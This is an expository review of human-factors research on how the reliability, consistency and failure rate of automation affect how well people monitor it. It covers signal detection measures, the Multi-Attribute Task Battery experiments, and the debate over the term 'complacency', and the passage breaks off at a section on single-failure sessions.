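# How the reliability and consistency of automation affect human monitoring

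## What it means to supervise automation that is usually right

Automation is machinery or software that does a task people once did by hand. Few automated systems run alone. In cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, a person usually watches the machine and steps in when it goes wrong. Since the early 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have asked how well people do this job when the machine rarely fails. Much of their evidence suggests that people supervising a steady, reliable machine miss many of its rare errors, though some findings do not fit this pattern.

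In a hypothetical bottling plant, a camera system inspects 10,000 bottles in a shift and diverts those it classes as cracked. One worker watches the bottles that the system lets through and removes any cracked ones. She also restocks the labelling machine beside the belt by hand. If 100 bottles are cracked and the system diverts 90 of them, the worker has to find the other 10 among more than 9,800 bottles.

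In 1981 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener asked whether "complacency" was a useful word for what goes wrong when pilots supervise automation that is usually right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the difficulty in industrial plants. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare signals, as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Adding an alarm doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. She argued that operators will not monitor the automatic system well after it has run acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log is a poor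 remedy because people copy down readings without taking them in. She offered no experiment to support the claim about long periods of acceptable running, though later researchers did test it.

### Level, consistency and the length of the good run

Reliability is the share of cases that the automation handles correctly, and the figure means little unless one knows which cases it covers. The camera system's reliability on cracked bottles is 90%. Consistency is how steady that share stays over time. A system that averages 90% might catch 90 in every 100 cracked bottles all week, or it might catch 98 in the mornings and 82 in the afternoons, when low sun shines into the lens. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) compared constant with variable reliability in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency* and found that the difference matters for the person watching.

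The time since the last visible failure is also distinct from reliability, because a fairly poor machine can run for an hour without an error and an excellent one may have failed a minute ago. If a cracked bottle slips past the worker, the good run still seems unbroken to her, so the first failure she notices may be the fifth that occurred.

People often treat these variables as one, partly because they tend to change together. Suppose the system has an independent 90% chance of diverting each cracked bottle. The chance that it diverts 20 in a row is then 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. At 99% reliability, it is about 82%. Raising reliability alone therefore also lengthens the unbroken runs and makes failures rarer. If people then miss more of the failures, any of the three changes might be responsible. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to control when the failures happen as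 well as how many there are.

### Two ways to score the outcome

An automation failure is a case that the automation handles wrongly and the person is supposed to catch. If the system misses 10 of 100 cracked bottles and the worker finds 6 of those 10, her failure detection rate is 60%. The other 4 reach customers, so the worker and the system together miss 4% of the cracked bottles.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose the plant gets a better camera system that misses only 5 cracked bottles, and the worker, now less watchful, finds 2 of them. Her failure detection rate drops from 60% to 40%, but 3 cracked bottles get out instead of 4. A smaller improvement in the camera system could make the overall result worse. If the new system misses 8 and she finds 3, then 5 get out. In general, the share of problem cases that gets through is (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*), where *r* is the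 system's reliability on those cases and *d* is the failure detection rate. With nobody watching, a system with 96% reliability would let through the same share as the original system and worker together.

Most experiments on monitoring report failure detection rates, the share of the automation's failures that the person catches. That is the right measure for studying human attention, but a plant manager deciding whether to buy an inspection camera needs to know how many defects would get past both the camera and the inspector.

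### Misses, false alarms and the response criterion

The camera system can go wrong in two ways. It can stay silent when there is a crack, which is an automation miss, or it can divert a sound bottle, which is an automation false alarm. They leave the supervisor with different work. A false alarm draws attention to itself, and she can pick up the diverted bottle and look at it. A miss gives her no cue, so she will find it only if she is inspecting the passing bottles for herself. The full invented counts for the shift are these:

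| | Cracked bottles (100) | Sound bottles (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| System diverts the bottle | 90 (hits) | 99 (false alarms) |
| System lets it pass | 10 (misses) | 9,801 (correct passes) |

The system's reliability is 98.9% when counted over all 10,000 bottles, compared with 90% over the cracked ones alone. The higher figure is almost no evidence that the system works well, because a system that never diverted a bottle would score 99%.

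Signal detection theory is the standard solution to this problem. Accuracy alone, as the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* explains, mixes up how well an observer can tell two states of the world apart with how much evidence the observer requires before responding. The camera, for example, might measure the brightness of reflections from each bottle. Cracked bottles reflect more on average, but some intact bottles reflect more than some cracked ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is the brightness at which the system diverts a bottle.

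Both can be worked out from the table, on the usual assumption that the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out methods for doing so. Let *H* be the share of cracked bottles diverted (0.90), *F* the share of sound bottles diverted (0.01), and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

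d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 1.28 − (−2.33) = 3.61.

A common measure of the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is about 0.52 here. A positive value means that the system is biased towards letting bottles pass. WISE's online statistics tutorial *Signal Detection* describes an observer with the same hit rate of 0.90 but a false alarm rate of 0.30. That observer's d′ is 1.81, half the camera's.

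Suppose an engineer lowers the brightness at which the system diverts a bottle, until it diverts 5% of the sound ones. The system is no better at telling cracked bottles from sound ones, so d′ is still 3.61, but it now catches 97 or 98 of the 100 cracked bottles. Misses fall from 10 to 2 or 3, while the number of sound bottles diverted rises from 99 to 495.

The same analysis applies to the worker, whose signal is a cracked bottle that the system has passed. She may miss it because hairline cracks are hard to see, which is a problem of sensitivity. She may glimpse a crack but want more evidence before stopping the belt, which reflects her criterion. Or she may have been loading labels at the time, in which case she had no evidence to weigh, and her hits and false alarms both go down. An experimenter who suspects this cause cannot identify it from the two statistics alone and has to find out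 where she was looking.

### Complacency, and the case against the word

Researchers have tried to define "complacency" more narrowly than its everyday sense of self-satisfied carelessness. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Their working definition, which Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) restate in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performance suffers as a result, typically through a missed failure or a late response.

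To show that the bottling worker was complacent, somebody has to state how often she should have looked at the belt, perhaps by calculating the best sampling rate, and then show that she looked less often. The 4 cracked bottles she missed are not enough evidence on their own.

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to the term "complacency" itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they used it as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things one can measure, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They recommended studying characteristics of performance and putting less weight on uncertain inferences about states of mind.

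Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, renewed the criticism of "complacency" after Parasuraman and Manzey's review. He repeated a warning the psychologist John Flach had given years earlier about circular reasoning: the pilot lost track of the situation because he was complacent, and we know he was complacent because he lost track of the situation. Dekker worried more about blame. He described a criminal trial in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been negligent in an accident that killed two people. He thought "complacency" could just as easily be used this way, because it makes an equipment design problem look like a character defect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, extended the criticism to the general practice of treating people as components of a work system.

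One defence, which Dekker credits to Joost de Winter, is that these terms are operational, meaning they stand only for whatever the experimenter measured and imply nothing about what is in anyone's head. Dekker answers that investigators and courts do not take them that way, and he seems to be right. A stronger defence is to measure how much operators look at the automation separately from how many failures they miss. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that inferring complacency from errors alone is circular, and point to comparison with an optimal monitoring rate as the alternative. They also cite eye-tracking research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display than operators who caught them. Such research could have found the opposite, which answers the charge that the idea of complacency cannot be refuted.

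However, the reply covers only the studies that do this. Researchers have often counted a missed failure or a slow response as complacency without looking further, and the 2004 objection still applies to that work. "Failure detection rate" is a safer description of what they measured. The definition is also awkward, because an operator who hardly looks does not meet its third part on a day when nothing fails. Better measurement also doesn't settle whether the operator is to blame. If watching less is a sensible way to divide attention between a reliable machine and a demanding manual task, a shortfall in monitoring is not evidence of a bad attitude.

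### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Many of the experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a desktop computer program that imitates the activities of an aircraft crew. Comstock and Arnegard built it at NASA's Langley Research Center and described it in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (1992). People with no flying experience can use it, and the experimenter scripts every event in advance.

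The screen has several windows. In the tracking task, a circular target drifts away from the centre and the person steers it back with a joystick. In the fuel task, the person tries to keep two tanks at 2,500 gallons each while both drain at 800 gallons a minute. They do this by switching on and off eight pumps that link the two tanks to four others. Pumps sometimes fail, and the person then has to reroute the fuel. The monitoring task shows four gauges, for the temperature and pressure of two engines. Each pointer wavers around the middle of its scale until a malfunction shifts it up or down, and the person then presses the key for that gauge. The screen also includes a radio task, which many automation experiments leave out.

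The original battery could automate tracking and fuel management but not the gauges, according to the history of the software in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024). Researchers needed automated gauges to study complacency, and *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy, 1992) describes a revised version that includes them. When a pointer goes out of range, the software detects the malfunction and corrects it after a built-in delay of 4 seconds, so that the person can see that the automation has worked. In a scripted automation failure, the correction never comes. The cue is quite subtle because a failure looks the same as a success for the first 4 seconds.

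Reliability in this set-up is the percentage of engine malfunctions that the software correctly identifies. The scripted failures are all automation misses, so this figure is comparable to the camera's 90% for cracked bottles, not its 98.9% for all bottles. For the same reason, we can learn little from the gauge task about how people respond to false alarms.

Before using the new version to study automation, Parasuraman and colleagues had 8 people do the tracking, fuel and gauge tasks by hand, singly, in pairs and all together. Performance on each task got worse when people had other tasks to do, and tracking and gauge monitoring declined most. So people doing all three tasks miss engine malfunctions even without automation. To show that automation causes people to miss failures, researchers need a comparison group that watches the same gauges by hand under the same load.

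## Constant versus variable reliability

One of the first laboratory attempts to produce complacency mostly failed. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each aircraft labeled with its altitude and speed, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The researchers told this group that the aid would miss a few and backing it up was an important part of the job.

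The aid missed two of the 24 pairs that appeared over the two hours, so its reliability on pairs was about 92%. One miss came in the first half-hour and the other near the end. The unaided students watched the same aircraft. All 20 students in each group caught the early pair, and 15 aided and 16 unaided students caught the late one. The aid made people slower at first. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to find the early pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. By the end the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily account for it. The gap closed because the unaided students had slowed down, while the aided students had hardly sped up.

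Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students to depend more on the aid as the session went on. They suggested that the students took the backup role seriously, and warned that a real system would fail far less often than theirs. According to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh thought the session was too short and the students had too little else to do. Session length looks like the weaker explanation, because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's own experiment also totalled two hours and the effect appeared within about 20 minutes.

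### The 1993 experiment

That experiment used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Parasuraman and colleagues described the design in a 1992 technical report, a year before the journal article. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while software handled the four engine gauges. Each person completed four sessions of three 10-minute blocks. Each block had 16 gauge malfunctions at unpredictable times.

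A red warning light came on when the software detected a malfunction. When the software missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, so the sign of an automation failure was a displaced pointer with no red light. The person then had 10 seconds from the start of the malfunction to press the right key. After that the pointer reset itself, and the person was not told that they had missed a failure.

The researchers compared four schedules of reliability, with about six people on each:

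| Schedule | Reliability | Failures per block | Failures in blocks 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant high | 87.5% (14 of 16) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant low | 56.25% (9 of 16) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable, high first | alternating 87.5% and 56.25% | 2, 7, 2, 7 … | 45 |
| Variable, low first | alternating 56.25% and 87.5% | 7, 2, 7, 2 … | 45 |

In blocks 11 and 12, the automation was switched off for all participants to imitate a catastrophic breakdown, so they had to handle all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves.

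The two constant schedules in the table average 45 failures in the first ten blocks, the same as the variable ones, and average reliability is about 72% in both cases. When the researchers pooled the constant groups and compared them with the variable groups, both sets of participants had therefore met the same number of failures on average, but they differed in how steady the automation's reliability was.

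Participants first practiced the three tasks manually for 10 minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. They were then told to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks because the gauges were now automated. They were also told that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that the groups would perform similarly at first and then diverge. They based this on "premature cognitive commitment", the psychologist Ellen Langer's term for a first impression that people stop re-examining. The results roughly matched the prediction. The gap was not significant in the first block, but it was significant in each of the other 11 and grew over time. After the fourth block, the variable group was catching more than 80% of failures, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In their 2010 review,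 Parasuraman and Manzey report overall detection rates of 82% with variable reliability and 33% with constant reliability.

When the automation shut down, the constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group. I think this is one of the more informative results, because everyone had exactly the same job in those last 20 minutes. The remaining difference must therefore come from what people had experienced earlier.

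Better monitoring did not seem to worsen the variable group's performance elsewhere. Its tracking and fuel management were no worse than the constant group's, and its response times were similar. Both groups had been equally good at catching malfunctions during the manual practice.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran a second experiment in which watching the gauges was the only task. Detection was close to perfect, whether reliability was constant or variable. This fits Thackray and Touchstone's result and is the main reason to think that the effect occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

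### Consistency or level?

The constant-high and constant-low groups did not differ significantly. People who faced seven failures every 10 minutes did about as badly as people who faced two, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The result supports their argument, because if the variable group had done better merely because failures came more often in its low-reliability blocks, the constant-low group should have done better still. The experiment is therefore evidence that consistency affects monitoring, but not that people monitor a more reliable machine less well.

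It is also not good evidence that level makes no difference, because a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. With six people in each group, a difference is significant on a standard test only if the group averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart, which is a very large effect in psychology. The constant-high group's scores were also coarse. Each of its six members had two failures to detect per block, or 12 in total, so catching one more changed the group's detection rate by 8 percentage points.

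Participants who looked mostly at the tracking and fuel windows were following the experimenters' instructions, which may help explain why the constant group's detection rate was as low as 33%. The instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups, because everyone received the same ones. Thackray and Touchstone had given their students nearly the opposite instructions.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to real equipment. The participants were not pilots and had practised for 10 minutes. Few machines alternate every 10 minutes between catching 14 of 16 problems and catching 9, and an operator who met two failures in 10 minutes would normally call for a repair. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could limit performance even with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but the highest reliability tested was 87.5%.

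It is unclear why variable reliability made people more watchful. The alternation was perfectly regular, so participants could in principle have learned it, and unpredictability may have had little to do with the result. Perhaps changing reliability stopped people from forming a fixed impression of the software. Or perhaps a bad block after a good one made the failures stand out, and the extra watchfulness lasted into the next good block. If this contrast explains the effect, one bad block might keep people alert for a while, and small random fluctuations might do nothing. Experimenters could separate these explanations by changing the length of the cycle, the size of the swing or its regularity. Later researchers mostly reused the original 10-minute alternation between the same two levels, so their replications don't show which explanation is right.

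### Replications with a missing group

In the original experiment the gauges were away from the centre of the screen, so people may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. They tested twelve non-pilots, six with reliability constant at 87.5% and six with reliability alternating between 87.5% and 56.25%. Even with the gauges in the centre, monitoring was again poor under constant reliability but not under variable reliability. There was no sign that either group was sacrificing performance on one task to do better on another.

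However, this experiment had no constant-low group. Prinzel explains that the researchers dropped it because the two constant groups had done equally badly before. In the first ten blocks, the constant group met 20 failures and the variable group 45, so the groups differed in reliability level as well as consistency. Attributing the results to consistency alone therefore depends on the earlier finding that level made no difference.

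Prinzel's own experiment on self-efficacy has the same limitation. He tested 30 people, most of them training for a private pilot's licence, on the schedules that Singh and colleagues had used. He scored monitoring with A′, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of non-failures correctly left alone. The variable condition scored 0.856 and the constant condition 0.772. If false alarms were equally common in both, the failure detection rates differed by about 17 percentage points, much less than the 49 points in the 1993 experiment. The gap may be smaller partly because Prinzel told participants to concentrate on all three tasks equally. He found no significant change over the four sessions, so the gap did not visibly grow.

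### Bagheri and Jamieson's replication

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto restored the missing group. Their paper appears in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the 2004 proceedings edited by Vincenzi. They tested 24 people, six on each of the original four schedules, and followed the published procedure as closely as they could.

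The constant-high group again did badly, significantly worse than each of the other three groups. To check whether failure frequency alone explained this, Bagheri and Jamieson compared it with the variable groups only in blocks where they also had 87.5% reliability. Everyone in this comparison faced two failures per block, but the variable groups still caught significantly more.

Unlike in 1993, the constant-low group's detection rate was close to that of the variable groups. In blocks with 56.25% reliability, the difference between constant and variable schedules was not significant, although the constant-low group did worse in 11 of the 12 blocks. That pattern may reflect a small effect of consistency, but the same six people produced all 12 results, so it is weaker evidence than 11 out of 12 independent results would be.

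Bagheri and Jamieson's data pose a serious problem for the usual reading of the 1993 experiment, which treats consistency itself as a cause of poor monitoring. In their data, the people who monitored poorly never had a period of frequent failures. The alternating schedules and the constant low-reliability schedule all included such periods, and people kept monitoring well under them. How often people had recently met failures could explain all of these results without any separate effect of consistency. Singh, Tiwari and Singh likewise found more complacency at high constant reliability in an experiment with 120 people. The case for consistency as a separate cause therefore rests heavily on about six people in the 1993 constant-low group.

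Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that the two experiments differed in a procedural detail missing from the published description. That detail may have been the instructions. Bagheri and Jamieson describe their three tasks as equally important, whereas the 1992 report describes participants as concentrating on the manual tasks. People who give the gauges the lowest priority may miss failures no matter how often they occur. This explanation is a guess, but an experiment that varied the instructions could test it.

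They also used an eye tracker to record where participants looked, 30 times a second. The constant-high group went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group. Across the whole experiment, longer gaps between looks correlated with lower detection rates (r = −0.57). Parasuraman and colleagues had seen no systematic difference in how participants scanned the screen, but they had only watched them informally on video.

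The constant-high group's gaps between looks lengthened over the first three blocks, but from the fourth block they shortened again and moved towards those of the other groups. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that people gradually become complacent. The detection rates alone did not show this change in looking. The difference in detection between schedules also did not change significantly from block to block, although it had in the original experiment. Participants' ratings of their trust in the automation did not differ significantly between groups either, though the test had only about a 30% chance of finding a difference.

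Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that the detection rates looked like complacency but the other measures did not. Their eye-tracking data show that the constant-high group looked less often, at least early on. However, they acknowledged that they had no optimal rate of looking to compare this with, which the standard definition of complacency requires. They studied a related case in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), where the experimenters told operators when reliability would be lower instead of leaving them to discover it.

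### Who shows the effect

Prinzel, Holly DeVries and colleagues asked in 2001 whether some people are more prone to the effect than others. They gave 40 undergraduates the three tasks in two 40-minute sessions, a day apart, with automation of either constant or variable reliability. One of their questionnaires, described by Gawron in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), was the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, on which people rate their agreement with 20 statements, such as that cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. They classed everyone who scored above the median as high in complacency potential.

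Monitoring was significantly worse only in the group that combined high complacency potential with constant reliability. The other three groups performed about equally well, according to *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002), which seems to describe the same experiment. Constant reliability therefore did no detectable harm to monitoring by people with low complacency potential.

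The same account reports worse tracking under variable reliability, which the earlier experiments had not found. Average tracking error was 28.94 under variable reliability and 17.20 under constant reliability. Perhaps people who could not rely on the software spent more time on the gauges and let the target drift. If so, part of the advantage of variable reliability came from taking attention away from tracking, and a designer would have to weigh that advantage against the larger tracking error.

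The scale may not measure complacency specifically. Scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday absent-mindedness, so the vulnerable group may have been people who were easily bored or forgetful. In Prinzel's later experiment, the effect of constant reliability depended on self-efficacy, meaning people's confidence in their ability to do the task. Those with low confidence monitored worse under constant reliability, while those with high confidence did well under either schedule. But participants could hand the tracking task to the automation when it became difficult, and 87% of the low-confidence group did so compared with none of the high-confidence group, so the two groups were not always doing the same work.

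Two further publications are probably not independent replications, because their participants seem to overlap with those of other reports. DeVries's (2001) master's thesis, *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, appears to report the same experiment as the 2001 study. *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* also found that participants caught fewer failures when reliability was constant, but its 24 non-pilots may be the same 24 people as in the 1992 report.

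## How failure detection changes with the level of reliability

People seem to catch a smaller share of a machine's failures when the machine is more reliable, although the experiments disagree. In the 1993 experiment, the groups with constant reliability of 56.25% and 87.5% did not differ significantly in failure detection. May, Molloy and Parasuraman found in the same year that people caught more failures when reliability was lower. They found no level of reliability low enough to eliminate complacency, since even people using quite unreliable automation caught fewer failures than people who monitored by hand.

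That comparison with manual monitoring is hard to interpret because two differences between the tasks would put people with automation at a disadvantage at any level of reliability, even if they were not complacent. People monitoring by hand normally get more signals and more practice, because they have to respond to every malfunction and not just those that the software leaves uncorrected. Also, where the software waits 4 seconds before correcting a gauge, a person backing it up has a reason to wait too, which uses up part of the time allowed for a response.

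### Groups that worked at different levels

In *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Bagheri and Jamieson found that the constant-low group, whose automation was 56.25% reliable, detected failures much better than the constant-high group. They suggested that this reliability might be low enough to cancel out any complacency that constant reliability produces. The constant-low group also looked at the gauges about as often as people whose automation alternated in reliability.

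Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, ran a much larger comparison. They gave 120 young non-pilots the usual tracking, fuel and gauge tasks, with the automation's reliability held constant at 25%, 50% or 87.5% for groups of 40. They admitted only people who had scored at least 60% on the gauges during manual practice, so all participants could do that task reasonably well. Half then trained with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60, before two 30-minute test sessions.

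The group whose automation was 25% reliable caught 59% of the failures. Both training groups averaged about 49%, which implies that the 50% and 87.5% reliability groups together averaged about 44%. Singh and colleagues concluded that high constant reliability increased complacency, but the decline was modest for such a wide range of reliability. Automation that corrects only one malfunction in four is of little use, yet the people monitoring it still missed about four failures in ten. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of around 35 percentage points, so the groups must have overlapped heavily.

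*Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System* (Singh, Singh and Saha, 2007) reports an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which 40 people monitored automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% and caught 41% of its failures. If the 87.5% group in the later experiment did about as well, the 50% group must have caught about 47%, and detection fell with each increase in reliability, from 59% to 47% to 41%.

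This estimate is uncertain. The 2007 paper reports a detection rate of 59.07% for people whose automation alternated between two levels, and the 2009 paper reports 59.06% for its 25% group. The match may be a coincidence, or the two papers may share data. The 2007 participants were also told to pay attention only to tracking and fuel, which probably lowered their detection rates.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, focused on reliability like that of real equipment. In two experiments, participants did a flying task by hand while watching several simulated aircraft displays for failures. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose and as participants gained experience with the system, and it was severely impaired at reliability levels that Bailey and Scerbo considered realistic.

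Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which seems to report the same two experiments, describes the complexity of the monitoring task as one of the most important influences. People did worse on displays that took more thought to check, and their performance on these kept falling as they gained experience. So people could supervise two equally reliable machines quite differently if one is easier to check.

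### Three displays watched at once

The main evidence against a decline comes from *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019). In this experiment, 96 people each monitored three automated displays at the same time, one 70% reliable, one 85% and one 95%. They caught roughly the same share of failures on each display, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the three throughout.

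Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, meaning that people judge the equipment as a whole instead of judging each part separately. Detection did get worse under high workload, so the experiment was sensitive enough to show at least one effect on monitoring.

People also failed to detect automation misses about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms. If they overlooked 20% of false alarms and 50% of misses, for example, they would catch 80% of the failures on a display that produced only false alarms, but 50% on an equally reliable display that produced only misses. Every failure in the gauge task is an automation miss, which may help explain why people catch so few of them.

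Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested an even wider range of levels. Each of 54 students worked at 30%, 60% or 90% reliability for four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took over manual control for short periods, and their detection improved while they had it. The abstract does not mention any effect of reliability level on detection. With 18 people at each level, two levels would have to differ by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for the result to be significant, which is more than the decline in the 120-person experiment.

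The table compares the experiments. The column on relative failures shows how many failures occur at each reliability level for each failure at the highest level, assuming the automation has the same number of cases to handle at all levels.

| Experiment | Reliability levels | People | Levels per person | Relative failures | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant groups | 56.25%, 87.5% | about 12 | one | 3.5 : 1 | no significant difference |
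| Bagheri and Jamieson, constant groups | 56.25%, 87.5% | 12 | one | 3.5 : 1 | significantly lower at 87.5% |
| Singh and colleagues | 25%, 50%, 87.5% | 120 | one | 6 : 4 : 1 | 59% at the lowest level, about 44% on average at the other two |
| Jones | 30%, 60%, 90% | 54 | one | 7 : 4 : 1 | abstract mentions no effect of level |
| Foroughi and colleagues | 70%, 85%, 95% | 96 | all three at once | 6 : 3 : 1 | roughly equal |

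### Between-person and within-person comparisons

The flat result is compatible with failure detection being lower in groups that use more reliable automation. People who look at three displays equally often will tend to catch similar shares of the failures on each, regardless of each display's reliability. But if trust is system-wide, a group watching three displays that are all 95% reliable may watch everything less closely, and catch a smaller share of the failures, than a group watching three that are all 70% reliable. Foroughi and colleagues' participants all watched the same mixture, with an average reliability of 83%, so their results can't show whether this would happen.

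A between-person comparison tests whether people adjust their overall watchfulness to their equipment. Foroughi and colleagues tested whether people divide their watchfulness according to the quality of each part. People may well adjust their overall watchfulness without dividing it this way. Running the same task with separate groups, each with three equally reliable displays, alongside a group with the original mix of reliability levels could test this.

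This probably explains much of the disagreement, but other differences could have contributed. Foroughi and colleagues counted false alarms as failures, and if people catch these fairly easily at any reliability, including them would make detection appear to vary less with reliability. The design also can't explain the 1993 null result, because that result came from separate groups. Small samples are a more likely reason.

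Another option is to have each person use the same machine at different levels of reliability on different days. This keeps the large differences between individuals from affecting the comparison, but someone who starts with low reliability may stay watchful when reliability rises. The alternating groups in the gauge experiments give some reason to expect this. The experimenter would have to vary the order of the levels and check whether the first day's results agree with the rest, since no earlier level could have influenced them.

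### A better machine or rarer failures?

Even where detection declines, higher reliability may not be what causes it. If a machine has to handle *M* malfunctions per block and its reliability is *r*, the number of failures left for the person is

*f* = *M*(1 − *r*).

In the 1993 design, each 10-minute block always has 16 malfunctions, so raising the automation's reliability always lowers the number of failures left for people to detect. If Singh, Tiwari and Singh kept the usual 16, their 25% reliability group met 12 failures per block, or one every 50 seconds, while their 87.5% group met two, or one every 5 minutes. The 87.5% group may have caught a smaller share of failures because its members trusted the automation more, or because people respond less readily to rare events in general, as they do when searching images for rare targets without automation.

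Two studies that measured trust in automation do not establish that it causes poor monitoring. Bailey and Scerbo found that trust rose and monitoring declined as reliability increased, but seeing few failures could have caused both. Poor monitoring could also increase trust. Bagheri and Jamieson found that people who trusted the automation more caught fewer failures (r = −0.39), but participants did not learn about the failures they had missed. Someone who missed most of them would have had good reason to trust the automation, because it would have seemed almost perfect.

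Bagheri and Jamieson's comparison of blocks with equal numbers of failures rules out the current failure rate as a complete explanation, but not the rate in the preceding blocks. The near-perfect detection in the second 1993 experiment is stronger evidence against a simple effect of rarity. Its participants, 16 people according to Singh, Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, only had to watch the gauges. If rarity alone made failures hard to catch, these people should have missed some too. Rarity could still matter in the multi-task condition if people learn that checking the gauges seldom reveals a failure. It would then work in much the same way as trust, and the two explanations would be difficult to tell apart even in principle.

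In Foroughi and colleagues' study, people caught about the same share of failures on the 70% display as on the 95% one. Failures were six times as common on the 70% display, assuming each display had the same number of cases, so any effect of rarity would have to depend on how often failures occur across all the displays together.

To separate reliability from failure rate, an experimenter can vary the number of malfunctions as well as the reliability. In this hypothetical design, each cell gives the number of failures per block:

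| | 8 malfunctions | 16 malfunctions | 32 malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% reliability | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 87.5% reliability | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A group with 8 malfunctions per block at 75% reliability and a group with 16 at 87.5% both get two automation failures per block. If only the number of failures per block affects detection, the two groups should detect the same share of failures. If only reliability affects detection, groups with the same reliability should detect the same share, however many malfunctions they get.

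Even this design leaves some ambiguity, because the two groups with two failures per block differ in how many malfunctions they see the software correct (6 versus 14). The group that sees 14 corrections might do worse because it trusts the software more, or because it has to pick out two failures from a larger number of moving pointers. No choice of numbers avoids this, because setting any two of *M*, *r* and *f* determines the third.

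Another approach is to change only what people believe about the software's reliability. The experimenter tells one group that the software is 95% reliable and another that it is 60% reliable, then shows both groups the same failures at the same times. Any difference in detection must then come from the belief. The difference might not last, though, because people will revise their beliefs after watching the software for a while.

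A better-matched manual group would also help. Its members would do the tracking and fuel tasks while monitoring the gauges without automation, and only two malfunctions would occur per block. If they caught nearly all the malfunctions, rarity could not be the main reason people with 87.5% reliable automation catch so few. If they missed about as many as people with automation do, much of what researchers have called automation-induced complacency would be the ordinary difficulty of noticing rare signals during a busy task.

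## The first failure after a long run without errors

Even the most reliable software in the 1993 experiment failed about every five minutes, whereas someone supervising real equipment may go months without seeing a failure. Researchers therefore designed sessions in which the automation fails only once.

A session with a single failure yields only one yes-or-no result per person, whereas each person in the gauge experiments had dozens of failures to catch. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 58% and 83% of people catching the failure, an experimenter needs about 50 people in each of two separate groups. Several of the experiments described here were much smaller.

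### One failure per session

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) divided 36 volunteers into three groups and made the automation fail once in each 30-minute session. When the volunteers had several tasks, 58% caught the failure, compared with 83% who caught a malfunction when monitoring by hand. When they had only one task, the figures were 88% and 100%.

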